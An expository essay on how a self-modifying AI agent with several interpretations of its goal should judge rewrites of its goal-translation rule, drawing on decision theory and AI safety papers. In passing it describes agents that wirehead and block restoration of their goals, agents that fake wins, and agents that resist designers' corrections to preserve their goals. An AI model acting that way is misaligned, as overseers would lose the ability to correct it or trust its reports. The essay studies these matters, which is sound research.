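# Which goal interpretation judges an AI's rewrite of its own goal-translation rule

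## An agent with several readings of its own goal

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It relies on a world model (much of the literature says "ontology"), which describes what states the world can be in and how actions change them, and a utility function, which gives each state or outcome a number for how well it serves the goal. The agent uses the world model to predict where each available action leads, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. According to Savage's representation theorem, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises it, if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, one can infer from those choices a world model and a utility function that the agent behaves as if it were using.

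A utility function assigns numbers to the states of one particular world model. An agent that learns may replace that model with a better one, and the new model may lack the states its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to translate its utility function into the new model before it can plan again. Sometimes it finds several defensible translations and has no way to tell which is correct. It then needs a rule for acting despite the ambiguity, and if it can modify its own program, it can also replace that rule with another. An agent would normally judge such a change by its goal, but here the meaning of the goal is in doubt, so it is unclear what standard the agent should use.

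### How a goal becomes undefined

De Blanc begins with an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function does too. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on giving goals to advanced AI systems, describes a more detailed case. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics want an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. In the agent's world model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent finds evidence of nuclei and quantum fields.

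The agent keeps running at this point. Suppose its utility function returns zero for any universe where carbon atoms aren't fundamental. Nearly all the universes that fit the evidence now score zero whatever the agent does, so they don't affect its decisions. The agent plans for the improbable universes that remain, such as one made of classical atoms that contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. It is unclear what the agent would do there in pursuit of diamonds.

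The obvious repair is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. That definition includes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of the six in the common form, carbon-12. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but weighs more. The old utility function has no term for neutrons, so it doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts in full. An interpretation of the goal is a candidate translation of the original utility function into the new world model, and "count every six-proton nucleus" and "count only carbon-12" are two such interpretations.

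Defining utility over the agent's sensor inputs could avoid the whole problem, since these stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent might manipulate. For example, an agent whose goal is to get webcam pictures of diamonds can do so without making any diamonds.

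Some concepts do carry over safely. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make identical predictions about a pair of observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable accounts for all the correlation between the two observables. They prove that the owner of one model can be certain that her variable is a function of the other model's variable, whatever that variable is, exactly when she could also work out her variable from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately, because it can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas and, once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another.

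The proof in one direction is that the other model can use either observable as its hidden variable, so her variable must be a function of each. In the other direction, any information that can be recovered from each observable alone must also be contained in whatever variable connects them.

So a goal about temperature may survive a change of physics. The guarantee holds only if the two models agree in their predictions about the chosen observables, and many sets of observables have no such variable. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on extending concepts to new situations, says in the podcast interview AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that there is sometimes one clear extrapolation, sometimes several routes, and sometimes a bit of both. He also puts wholesale changes of world model on a continuum with much smaller ones, so an agent could face this ambiguity without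 a revolution in physics.

### De Blanc's map and the corridor

De Blanc proposes to compute the translation. His world models have a finite set of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a further table S gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Call the old model 0 and the new model 1. The method looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. Once the agent has φ, translation is mechanical. The new utility of a state s is the average old utility of the states to which φ sends it:

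U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t), where t runs over the old states.

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly identical. He therefore adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Translating a state of the new model with φ, applying action x in the old model, and translating the result back with ψ should give nearly what the new model predicts for x directly. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the sensor readings should also match after translation.

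"Close" here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q this is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two coincide and grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely. Writing D for the divergence summed over all starting states, the agent picks φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁ψ).

De Blanc's program minimised this total by hill-climbing, starting from random numbers and repeatedly making changes that lowered it. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, a pair of maps that no small change improves even though a quite different pair would do better. The search found several of these, and de Blanc ran it ten times and published the best result.

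De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the old utility function gives 1 to place 4 and 0 to the rest. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The table below gives the best map that the program found. The last column applies the same map to a goal that he does not consider, standing at the old place 3.

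| Place in the new corridor | Old place under φ | New utility, goal "right end" | New utility, goal "place 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the intuitive answer for the right end, which is an easy case because the right end has its own sensor reading that ties the old state to the new one. The middle of the corridor has no such reading. An agent that used to want place 3 would now want place 4 and be about half satisfied with place 3, which looks like a blend of "third from the left" and "next to the right end". De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the recovery in the middle of the new corridor, where place 3 returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely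 to come back as either of its neighbours.

For the original goal, standing at the right end seems most plausible to him (interpretation A). But "stretching plausibility a bit", he allows that the agent should perhaps stand one step away from the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected (interpretation B). A possible reason for B is that the old right end was three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, three steps from the left end is place 4, which is one step from the right end.

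B rests on de Blanc's intuition, while his program's best map gives place 4 a utility of zero. If the smallest divergence decides the matter, A is the right reading. But divergence may not be the right test. De Blanc himself describes the method as ad hoc, and the divergence measures how well the two models imitate each other, which is not obviously what the goal was about.

Colthurst (2013) raises a version of this objection. Suppose an agent believes a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its utility equals its position. It then learns that there are really a hundred, numbered 0 to 99, with ten for each old one. Composing the old utility function with the map φ gives a staircase on which positions 90 to 99 all score 9. Colthurst thinks the agent more likely wants a smooth ramp, with utility equal to a tenth of the new position. If each step reduces the agent's utility slightly (by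 less than 0.1), it stops at 90 on the staircase but walks to 99 on the ramp. A commenter replied that φ is a map to probabilities, so the composed utility can change smoothly too. That requires φ itself to spread its probabilities smoothly, but in this example each new position belongs to exactly one old one.

Colthurst would have the agent choose between the staircase and the ramp by giving it a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetric and simple ones. He calls the source of such a prior "meta-preferences" but concedes that this is only a name, which still leaves somebody to decide how much smoothness matters.

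### Rules for acting on several interpretations

Suppose the agent keeps both A and B. Its translation rule determines how it acts when it has several interpretations and does not know which is correct. The simplest rule is to follow one interpretation and ignore the other, as an agent would if it kept only the best map from the hill-climb.

Under the weighted-average rule, the agent gives each interpretation a fixed weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of scores. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that when a robot is unsure of its reward function, maximising expected reward over the whole distribution is the same as planning with the mean reward function. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the agent behaves exactly like one whose single goal is w·A + (1 − w)·B, so its uncertainty no longer makes it cautious.

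"Inverse Reward Design" uses the maximin rule to make the agent cautious. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option whose worst score across the interpretations is highest. In the paper's example, a designer writes a robot's reward function with grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later meets lava. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore treats all these weights as possible and plans for the worst of them. In simulated grid worlds, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. However, it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

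Any use of maximin has to consider two details of that work, which are how often to take the worst case and where to set the zero point of the scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the worst case once for a whole route with taking it afresh at every time step. Taking it at every step is more conservative, because a different reward function can be the worst one each time. It also worked better in their comparison, though they suspect this came from the approximations in their inference. The zero point matters because adding a constant to every option's score under a single interpretation may change which option maximin picks, though it never changes which one the weighted average picks. Maximin therefore needs a reference point that makes the scores of different interpretations comparable.

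Under the unanimity rule, the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that no interpretation ranks lower and at least one ranks higher. The idea comes from Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), an economic theory of choice under uncertainty that he first circulated in 1986. Bewley uses a set of probability distributions rather than utility functions, and his test is slightly stricter because an option must have a higher expected value than the status quo under every distribution. Unlike maximin, which ranks any two options, unanimity often leaves a pair unranked, and Bewley accepts that his theory then cannot predict the choice. He also grants that keeping to the status quo is an extra assumption, which rationality permits but does not require.

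Finally, the agent can defer to its designers by asking them what they meant and acting on the reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to handling misspecified goals. But *Ontology identification* notes that an agent whose old model described programmers as things made of carbon atoms may no longer be sure where its programmers are in the new model.

Writers do not always say which rule they favour. *Reward splintering for AI design*, for example, recommends a "conservative mix" when several ways of extending a goal remain after every attempt to choose between them. That term could describe either maximin or an average with cautious weights.

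A rewrite is a self-modification that replaces the agent's translation rule with another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) distinguishes two ways an agent's utility function can change. The agent can choose the change as an action because it rates higher under the current function, or the designers can build in periodic redefinition, which happens regardless of how it rates under the current function. A rewrite here is a chosen action, so the agent must compare it with leaving the rule alone, and the standard it uses for that comparison is the one that judges the rewrite.

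### Two menus

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the agent will spend tomorrow in the five-place corridor. Its score by A is the fraction of the day it stands at the right end, and its score by B is the fraction it stands one step away. In the morning it will face one of two equally likely menus, where a menu is the set of options in one decision. Which menu it faces has no bearing on which interpretation is correct.

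On menu 1, the agent can either stand at the right end all day, which is worth 1 under interpretation A and 0 under B, or take a compromise worth 0.4 under each. In the compromise, it spends 40 per cent of the day at the right end, 40 per cent one step from it, and the rest switching between them. On menu 2, the agent can either stand one step from the right end all day, which is worth 0 under A and 1 under B, or take the same compromise.

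An agent that follows A takes the all-day option on menu 1, since 1 beats 0.4, and the compromise on menu 2, since 0.4 beats 0. Its average score is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 by A and (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2 by B. An agent that follows B averages 0.2 by A and 0.7 by B. An agent that weights A and B equally values each all-day option at 0.5 and the compromise at 0.4, so it takes the all-day option on both menus and averages 0.5 by each interpretation. An agent that applies maximin to each menu as it arrives always takes the compromise, whose worst score is 0.4, over the all-day option, whose worst score is 0.

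| Translation rule | Choice on menu 1 | Choice on menu 2 | Average score by A | Average score by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | right end all day | compromise | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Follow B | compromise | one step away all day | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Equal-weight average | right end all day | one step away all day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximin, menu by menu | compromise | compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Unequal weights add no new row to the table. With weight w on A, the all-day options are worth w on menu 1 and 1 − w on menu 2, against 0.4 for the compromise. For any w between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent acts as it does with equal weights; above 0.6 it acts as if it followed A, and below 0.4 as if it followed B. The value of the compromise matters more. If it were worth more than 0.5 under each interpretation, the equal-weight agent would also take it on both menus, and the last two rows would be the same. Applying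 maximin menu by menu also affects the result, because an agent that applied it once to a plan for both menus would compare averages like those in the table and might choose differently.

The table has no row for unanimity because the rule's result depends on the status quo. If the agent's default is the compromise, each all-day option scores lower than the default under one interpretation, so the agent stays at (0.4, 0.4), with A's score listed first. If the default is to stand idle at the left end, which scores 0 under both interpretations, then on either menu the all-day option and the compromise both pass the unanimity test, and the rule does not choose between them. Bewley's stricter version would allow only the compromise. Deferral gives (0.7, 0.2) if the designers answer "A" and (0.2, 0.7) if they answer "B", not counting any loss from asking.

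Now suppose the agent applies maximin to each menu separately, and can rewrite its rule without penalty before it knows which menu is coming. Following A is the best rule in the table by A's scores, and following B is the best by B's. The equal-weight rule scores higher than the agent's current rule on both interpretations. But the agent currently acts on maximin, not on A, B or their average. Which of these four should it use to choose among the rules?

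## What it means to judge a rewrite by the current goal

The standard answer in the literature on self-modifying agents is that an agent judges any change to itself by the goal it has now. Several authors have proved versions of this for agents with one clear goal. For the agent in the corridor, the answer is incomplete because three different things could count as its current goal.

### The argument for keeping a goal

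Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro explains in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a change to an agent's program affects everything the agent does afterwards, so even a slight change to its goal may make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. For example, an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them will work against what it used to value. Omohundro adds that an agent has to make its present goals very clear before it modifies itself, so that later versions will serve them. The agent in the corridor cannot do this because it doesn't know whether its goal is A or B.

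*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. Until it switches, its only criterion for deciding which goal is better is how many paperclips each choice would produce.

An agent that judges a rewrite by its current goal may still choose to change that goal. Omohundro lists three such cases. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the agent for the time that copy has the value zero. The stored function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might add a taste for retribution to its goal and show this to its rivals, which makes its threats credible. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds the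 case of a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. Obeying may then be the best choice by the standard of paperclips.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, builds the same test into a design. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. Before making a rewrite, it must prove that switching to the new code has higher utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. The proof takes into account every rewrite the machine might find later if it kept searching. The machine can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber concludes that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one, meaning that a single utility function judges the rewrites, the rewrites of the rewriting procedure,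 and so on.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves that an agent judging by its current goal will not modify itself. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy that will make the next choice. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after any history of actions and observations. Hibbard shows in Proposition 4 that the best policy always picks itself as its successor, provided the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. If a rival policy had a higher average value over the possible next observations, it would need a higher value after at least one of them. But the agent's own policy already picks the best continuation after every observation, so no rival can have a higher value after any of them.

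### How three agents value a changed self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that the result depends on how the agent calculates the value of its future. In their model, an action a has two parts: a move in the world and the choice of a successor, which can be a new policy or a new utility function. The environment replies with a percept e, which is whatever the agent observes next. The value of taking action a after history h has the form

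Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ · V(hae)].

Here E is the probability-weighted average over percepts, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V is the value of everything that comes later. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in which utility function they use for u and whose choices they assume when calculating V.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to act in future |
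|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | current or future (the result is the same) |
| Ignorant | its current one | current |
| Realistic | its current one | future |

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins. The agent discovers a bug that changes its utility function to a constant 1 if it types a certain command instead of a move.

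The hedonistic agent types the command because it scores its future with the function it will have afterwards. That function gives everything the maximum score, so no other plan can do better. Once the function has changed, the agent has no reason to play well. At worst, it acts only to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

The ignorant agent scores the future with its current function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its moves even if it modifies itself. Because the command seems to make no difference, the agent is indifferent to it and may type it by accident, then play badly.

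Only the realistic agent reliably leaves the command alone. It predicts that a successor with constant utility would win fewer games, so the change scores lower under its current utility function. It might still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, because the result covers changes to the utility function, not to the percepts that the function takes as input.

### Why the realistic agent stays on course

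Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 16 that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function, u₁, then every policy it later adopts makes choices that are as good by u₁ as the initial policy's would have been. The agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but not in a way that makes its choices worse by u₁. Hibbard shows only that there is an optimal policy that doesn't modify itself, while Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that never arise.

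The proof is by induction and starts from the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal by u₁ today. A successor that would choose badly tomorrow after one particular percept can at best match the initial policy after every other percept, because the initial policy is already optimal. The value of adopting a successor is an average over percepts, and every percept has a positive probability in this model, so adopting this successor has a lower value than keeping the initial policy. A policy that is optimal today would therefore not pick it, which means that tomorrow's policy is optimal too. The same argument applies to each later day.

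Theorem 16 also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor the next percept depends on which modifications the agent has made. The ultimatum and the threat of retribution break this assumption, because other agents respond to the goal they see. The corridor case satisfies it, because the agent's rule doesn't affect which menu the agent faces.

Everitt and colleagues include judging by the current function in their definition of a realistic agent, so they don't show that rationality requires it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rationality doesn't require it. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it stops pursuing it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who needs two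 days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue and knowingly makes a choice that will prevent it.

The disagreement is about whether having a goal includes caring about what happens after one has lost it. A utility function over the whole future includes this by definition. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory and finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires even when those desires are random. The scores in the corridor case are also forward-looking, since they measure how well tomorrow goes by A or by B, whatever rule the agent is running by then.

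If u₁ contains an error, the realistic agent will resist designers who try to fix it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for ways to avoid this problem by constructing goals that let an agent accept updates to them.

### Three candidates for the current goal

These results assume that the agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function defined on every outcome. Everitt and colleagues define theirs on histories of actions and percepts. A history stays the same when the agent revises its world model, so their agent never has to translate its goal.

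Hibbard comes closer to the corridor problem. His utility functions begin as descriptions, which the agent has to match to something in the world model it learns. In one example, the description picks out the environment variable that the agent does not observe. The learned model has three environment variables and the agent observes two of them, so exactly one matches. Hibbard notes that there could have been no match or several, and relies on designers to write descriptions that will fit. With several matches, his agent would be in the same position as the agent in the corridor. Its "current goal" could be the original utility function, one of the interpretations, or the translation rule.

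The original utility function, which the designers gave the agent, has no values for the places in the five-place corridor, so it can't rank the rules. If the program returns zero for any state it doesn't recognise, every rule ties, and the outcome depends on how the agent handles ties. An agent that follows Hibbard's convention keeps maximin because no alternative is strictly better, and so does a Gödel machine in its usual form. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that makes any rewrite it can prove to be no worse, and that version would adopt the first alternative it examined. If the agent still gives the old world model a tiny probability, that world may break the tie, just as improbable universes decided the diamond-making agent's plans.

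An interpretation gives a number to every state of the new model, so Theorem 16 applies to any agent that maximises one. The agent in the corridor runs maximin instead, which is not the best rule by A or by B, so it fails the theorem's condition that the initial policy be optimal. If A is the current goal, the agent should switch to following A, which scores 0.7 against maximin's 0.4. If B is the current goal, it should switch to following B for the same reason. After either switch, it would resist switching again. The goal-preservation argument gives the agent a reason to keep whichever interpretation it adopts, but no reason to adopt one over the other.

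The agent also can't test a translation rule the way it tests a prediction. Hibbard notes that Proposition 4 doesn't prevent an agent from improving its world model, because the agent evaluates predictions against its past observations. It evaluates changes to its utility function by how much utility they will produce. In the corridor, past observations don't favour A or B, so the agent has to judge the rule by future utility, which requires knowing what counts as utility.

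The remaining candidate is the translation rule that now runs the agent. It has a good claim to be the current goal, since it determines what the agent does. The rule can even be written as a utility function. Everitt and colleagues observe that any policy is optimal for a function that gives full utility when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and zero otherwise. If the rule is maximin, such a function rewards the agent for doing what maximin would do, and the agent would refuse any rewrite that changed its choices. If the rule had a bug, the agent would refuse to fix it for the same reason. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls for standards that can be tested independently of the rule under revision, but this function is just the rule in another form.

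Applying the rule to the choice between rules, as the agent would to any other choice, is more informative. A weighted-average agent would compare the rules' weighted scores. It already behaves as if it had a single goal, so Theorem 16 covers it. Maximin doesn't reduce to a single goal in this way, because no weights would make an agent take the compromise on both menus.

### Where the proof fails under maximin

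Suppose the agent uses maximin to judge whole rules, scoring each rule by the lower of its average scores under A and B. Comparing the rule of following B with the equal-weight rule shows the problem with the proof. The two rules choose differently on menu 1 but make the same choice on menu 2.

| | Follow B | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| Menu 1, scores by A and B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
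| Menu 1, worst score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Menu 2, scores by A and B | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Menu 2, worst score | 0 | 0 |
| Average scores by A and B | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Worst average score | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Judged by worst scores, the equal-weight rule does worse than following B on menu 1 and no better on menu 2. In the induction that Everitt and colleagues use, this would make it worse overall. Yet its worst average is 0.5, against 0.2 for following B. Hibbard's proof fails at the same step, because the equal-weight rule is better overall without being better after any single observation.

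The reason is that the worst interpretation can change from one menu to the next. Under the equal-weight rule, B does badly on menu 1 and A does badly on menu 2. Each makes up its loss on the other menu, but a menu-by-menu comparison of worst scores counts both losses and neither gain. In general, if p(e) is the probability of observation e and Vᵢ(e) is the value by interpretation i after that observation, then

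minᵢ Σₑ p(e) · Vᵢ(e) ≥ Σₑ p(e) · minᵢ Vᵢ(e).

The two sides are equal when the same interpretation is worst, or tied for worst, after every observation. This is always true with only one utility function, so the two sides are interchangeable in the proofs.

The induction does work for an agent that judges by the right-hand side, taking the worst score on each menu and then averaging. By that measure, following B scores 0.2 and the equal-weight rule scores 0. Theorem 16's guarantee does not cover an agent that instead takes the worst case once, over the whole day. Such an agent may rank another rule above maximin, as it does here by 0.5 to 0.4.

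A Gödel machine could use such a standard. Schmidhuber lets u be any formalisable utility function and mentions worst-case performance as an alternative to expected performance, so u could be the lower of the two average scores. His theorem would still guarantee that every rewrite is an improvement by u when the machine makes it, but not that a machine that starts with maximin keeps it.

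## How each interpretation, and a weighted average of them, would judge

If interpretation A is the judge, following A ranks first (0.7), then the equal-weight rule (0.5), maximin (0.4) and following B (0.2). If B is the judge, following A and following B swap places. The agent would drop maximin under either interpretation, but what it should adopt instead depends on which one is the judge.

### Why every interpretation favours itself

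Write R(m) for the option that rule R picks on menu m, and p(m) for the probability of that menu. The score of R by A is

A(R) = Σₘ p(m) · A(R(m)).

An agent that follows A picks the option with the highest A-score on every menu, so no rule can make this sum larger. The same is true for B, for "stand at the left end", and for any other way of scoring the places, however absurd it is as a reading of the original goal.

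Similarly, Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of their realistic agents "nearly tautological" because the agents maximise the same quantity that measures their performance. So if interpretation A ranks following A first, that is no evidence that A is correct.

The philosopher David Lewis found this problem in methods of learning from evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compares searching for such a method to using consumer magazines to choose a consumer magazine, since you would already need to know which one to read. He also borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

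Lewis still thinks that a method has to be immodest, because anyone who trusts a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate should switch to the rival. But immodesty isn't enough. In the family of methods that Lewis studied, he found exactly one immodest method for any given sample, and for some samples it was terrible. After a single object of some kind had been observed, it would assign probability 1 to the next object being of that kind too.

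Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, applies the test to theories of rational choice. He calls a theory self-recommending (here, "self-endorsing") if it is permissible to use by its own standards. He rejects every theory that fails, on the grounds that using the correct theory of rational choice could never be irrational. Passing proves little, though, because a theory that permits every option also permits itself.

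The test is only useful if some candidates fail it. In *Lewis on immodest inductive models*, Spielman argued that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly and that all the admissible methods in the family are immodest, which would make the criterion worthless. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, still treated immodesty as a condition of stable trust. Whoever was right about inductive methods, Spielman's complaint applies to interpretations because they all pass, so the test can't help us choose between A and B.

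### When A would favour a different rule

The argument shows that no rule scores higher by A than following A, but another rule may tie with it. For example, an agent might have to spend half the day at the right end and choose whether to spend the other half one step away or at the left end. Both options score 0.5 by A, but by B the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. A rule that follows A and uses B to break ties therefore scores as well by A as following A alone, so A gives the agent no reason to make or refuse that rewrite. Everitt and colleagues call such modifications "essentially harmless", meaning harmless by the initial utility function. If that function is A, a rewrite that always breaks ties against B is also harmless in this sense.

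The sum is also right only if a successor does what its rule prescribes. A buggy program that tried to follow A but picked the wrong option half the time would average 0.7 on menu 1 and 0.2 on menu 2, or 0.45 overall. A reliable equal-weight program would do better by A's own scores, at 0.5. The two would tie if the buggy program erred 40 per cent of the time. Pettigrew considers a related worry, that the correct theory might be too demanding for anyone to use, and sets it aside by assuming that whoever uses a theory picks an option it permits. An agent can't safely assume this about code it hasn't yet written.

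Other parties may also react to the rule itself. Suppose an operator can read the agent's program and offers a second day in the corridor to any agent whose rule selects the compromise on both menus. Over the two days, maximin now scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by A, while following A still gets one day and scores 0.7. Rewriting the rule to maximin is therefore better by A, and it is also better by B. A promise would be less effective than a rewrite, because an agent that still followed A would break its promise as soon as it faced menu 1. Threats can have the same effect as offers. If the operator closed the corridor for half the day to any agent that followed A, that rule's score would fall to 0.35, and switching to equal weights would be better by A.

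The argument doesn't cover these cases because an option's value in them depends on which rule the agent runs, so one can't compare the rules menu by menu. Theorem 16 assumes these cases don't arise. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals have some integrity. It is much less reasonable for an agent whose code other people can read.

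### The weighted average as judge

Now let the judge be a weighted average, with weight w on A and 1 − w on B. The judge's score for a rule R is the weighted sum of its two averages, which one can rearrange:

w · A(R) + (1 − w) · B(R) = Σₘ p(m) · [w · A(R(m)) + (1 − w) · B(R(m))].

A weighted-average agent maximises the bracket on the right on each menu, so every term is as large as possible and no rule can have a higher total. This step fails for maximin. A weighted-average rule therefore endorses itself, with the same exceptions as before.

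The table gives the judge's score for each rule under two choices of weight.

| Translation rule | Weight 0.5 on A | Weight 0.8 on A |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Follow B | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximin, menu by menu | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a weight of 0.5 on A, the equal-weight rule scores highest. With 0.8, an agent does best by behaving as if it followed A, which scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. An agent using an average with 0.8 on A behaves that way on these two menus, but not on every menu. For example, it might be offered either half a day at the right end and half a day idle, or 45 per cent of the day at the right end and 55 per cent one step away. It would take the second option (0.47 against 0.4), while an agent that followed A would take the first.

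No weights put maximin first, because the equal-weight rule scores higher under both A and B. A weighted average can't determine which weights are right, because each weighting ranks its own rule first, just as A and B do. A judge with weight 0.5 would reject a rewrite to the 0.8 rule, by 0.50 to 0.45, and a judge with weight 0.8 would reject the reverse, by 0.60 to 0.50.

The proof requires the agent to use the same weights and the same scale on every menu and in the final judgement. Suppose an agent instead puts weight 0.3 on A when it faces menu 1 and 0.7 when it faces menu 2. It values the all-day option at 0.3 each time, so it takes the compromise and ends up with 0.4 by both interpretations. Maximin makes the same choices, and can be seen here as averaging with weights that shift, on each menu, towards the interpretation by which the all-day option scores lower.

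Expected utility theory also takes a weighted average, using the probabilities of states of the world as weights, and Pettigrew reports that Savage's version of it recommends itself. *Choosing How to Choose*, by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, contrasts it with theories that allow for attitudes to risk. Under some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions lie ahead, those theories forbid following their own advice. Weighted averaging thus has a property that serious rivals lack, though it is less clear what the weights on interpretations are than what the weights in expected utility theory are.

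### What the weights could mean

A and B differ only in how much value they assign to where the agent stood during the day. Under both, the corridor has the same five places and the agent was in the same place at every moment. So a weight of 0.8 on A can't be a probability about what the corridor is like.

The 0.8 could be a credence (a degree of belief) about what the designers intended. If they wanted the agent at the right end because there is a door there, they meant A, and an agent that doesn't know about the door can still assign a probability to that. The weighted score is then the expected degree to which the day goes as the designers intended, and evidence about their intentions could shift the weights. This seems to be the most natural reading, but it requires the designers to have had an intention. If they thought the corridor had four places, they may never have considered a fifth.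 In that case 0.8 is at best a guess about what they would say if asked, which might depend on how the question was put.

A weight could also measure how well an interpretation fits the structure of the two world models. De Blanc's method gives each map between models a divergence, and an agent could give more weight to maps with lower divergence. A common formula makes each weight proportional to exp(−β · D), where D is the divergence and β sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. If the divergence is one unit larger for the map behind B than for the map behind A, then with β = 0.3 the weight on A is 0.57, and the agent acts as it would with equal weights. With β = 1 the weight is 0.73, and the agent acts as if it followed A. The choice of β alone decides which rule wins, and nothing in either world model fixes it. Even if β were settled, a good fit between the two models may have little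 to do with what the goal was about.

The remaining possibility is that someone stipulates the weights. Stipulated weights can't be mistaken, because there is no fact they are supposed to match. The average is then a new goal that someone chose, and its self-endorsement is the same tautology as A's. But even if the weights are arbitrary, as long as both are positive and fixed, the agent will never settle on a rule when another available rule is better by both A and B, because the better rule would also have a higher weighted sum. Maximin, applied menu by menu, doesn't guarantee this.

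### Following the most probable interpretation

An agent could avoid most of these difficulties by using only the order of the weights and following the most probable interpretation alone. In the example above, A is the most probable for any positive β, so the exact value of β doesn't matter.

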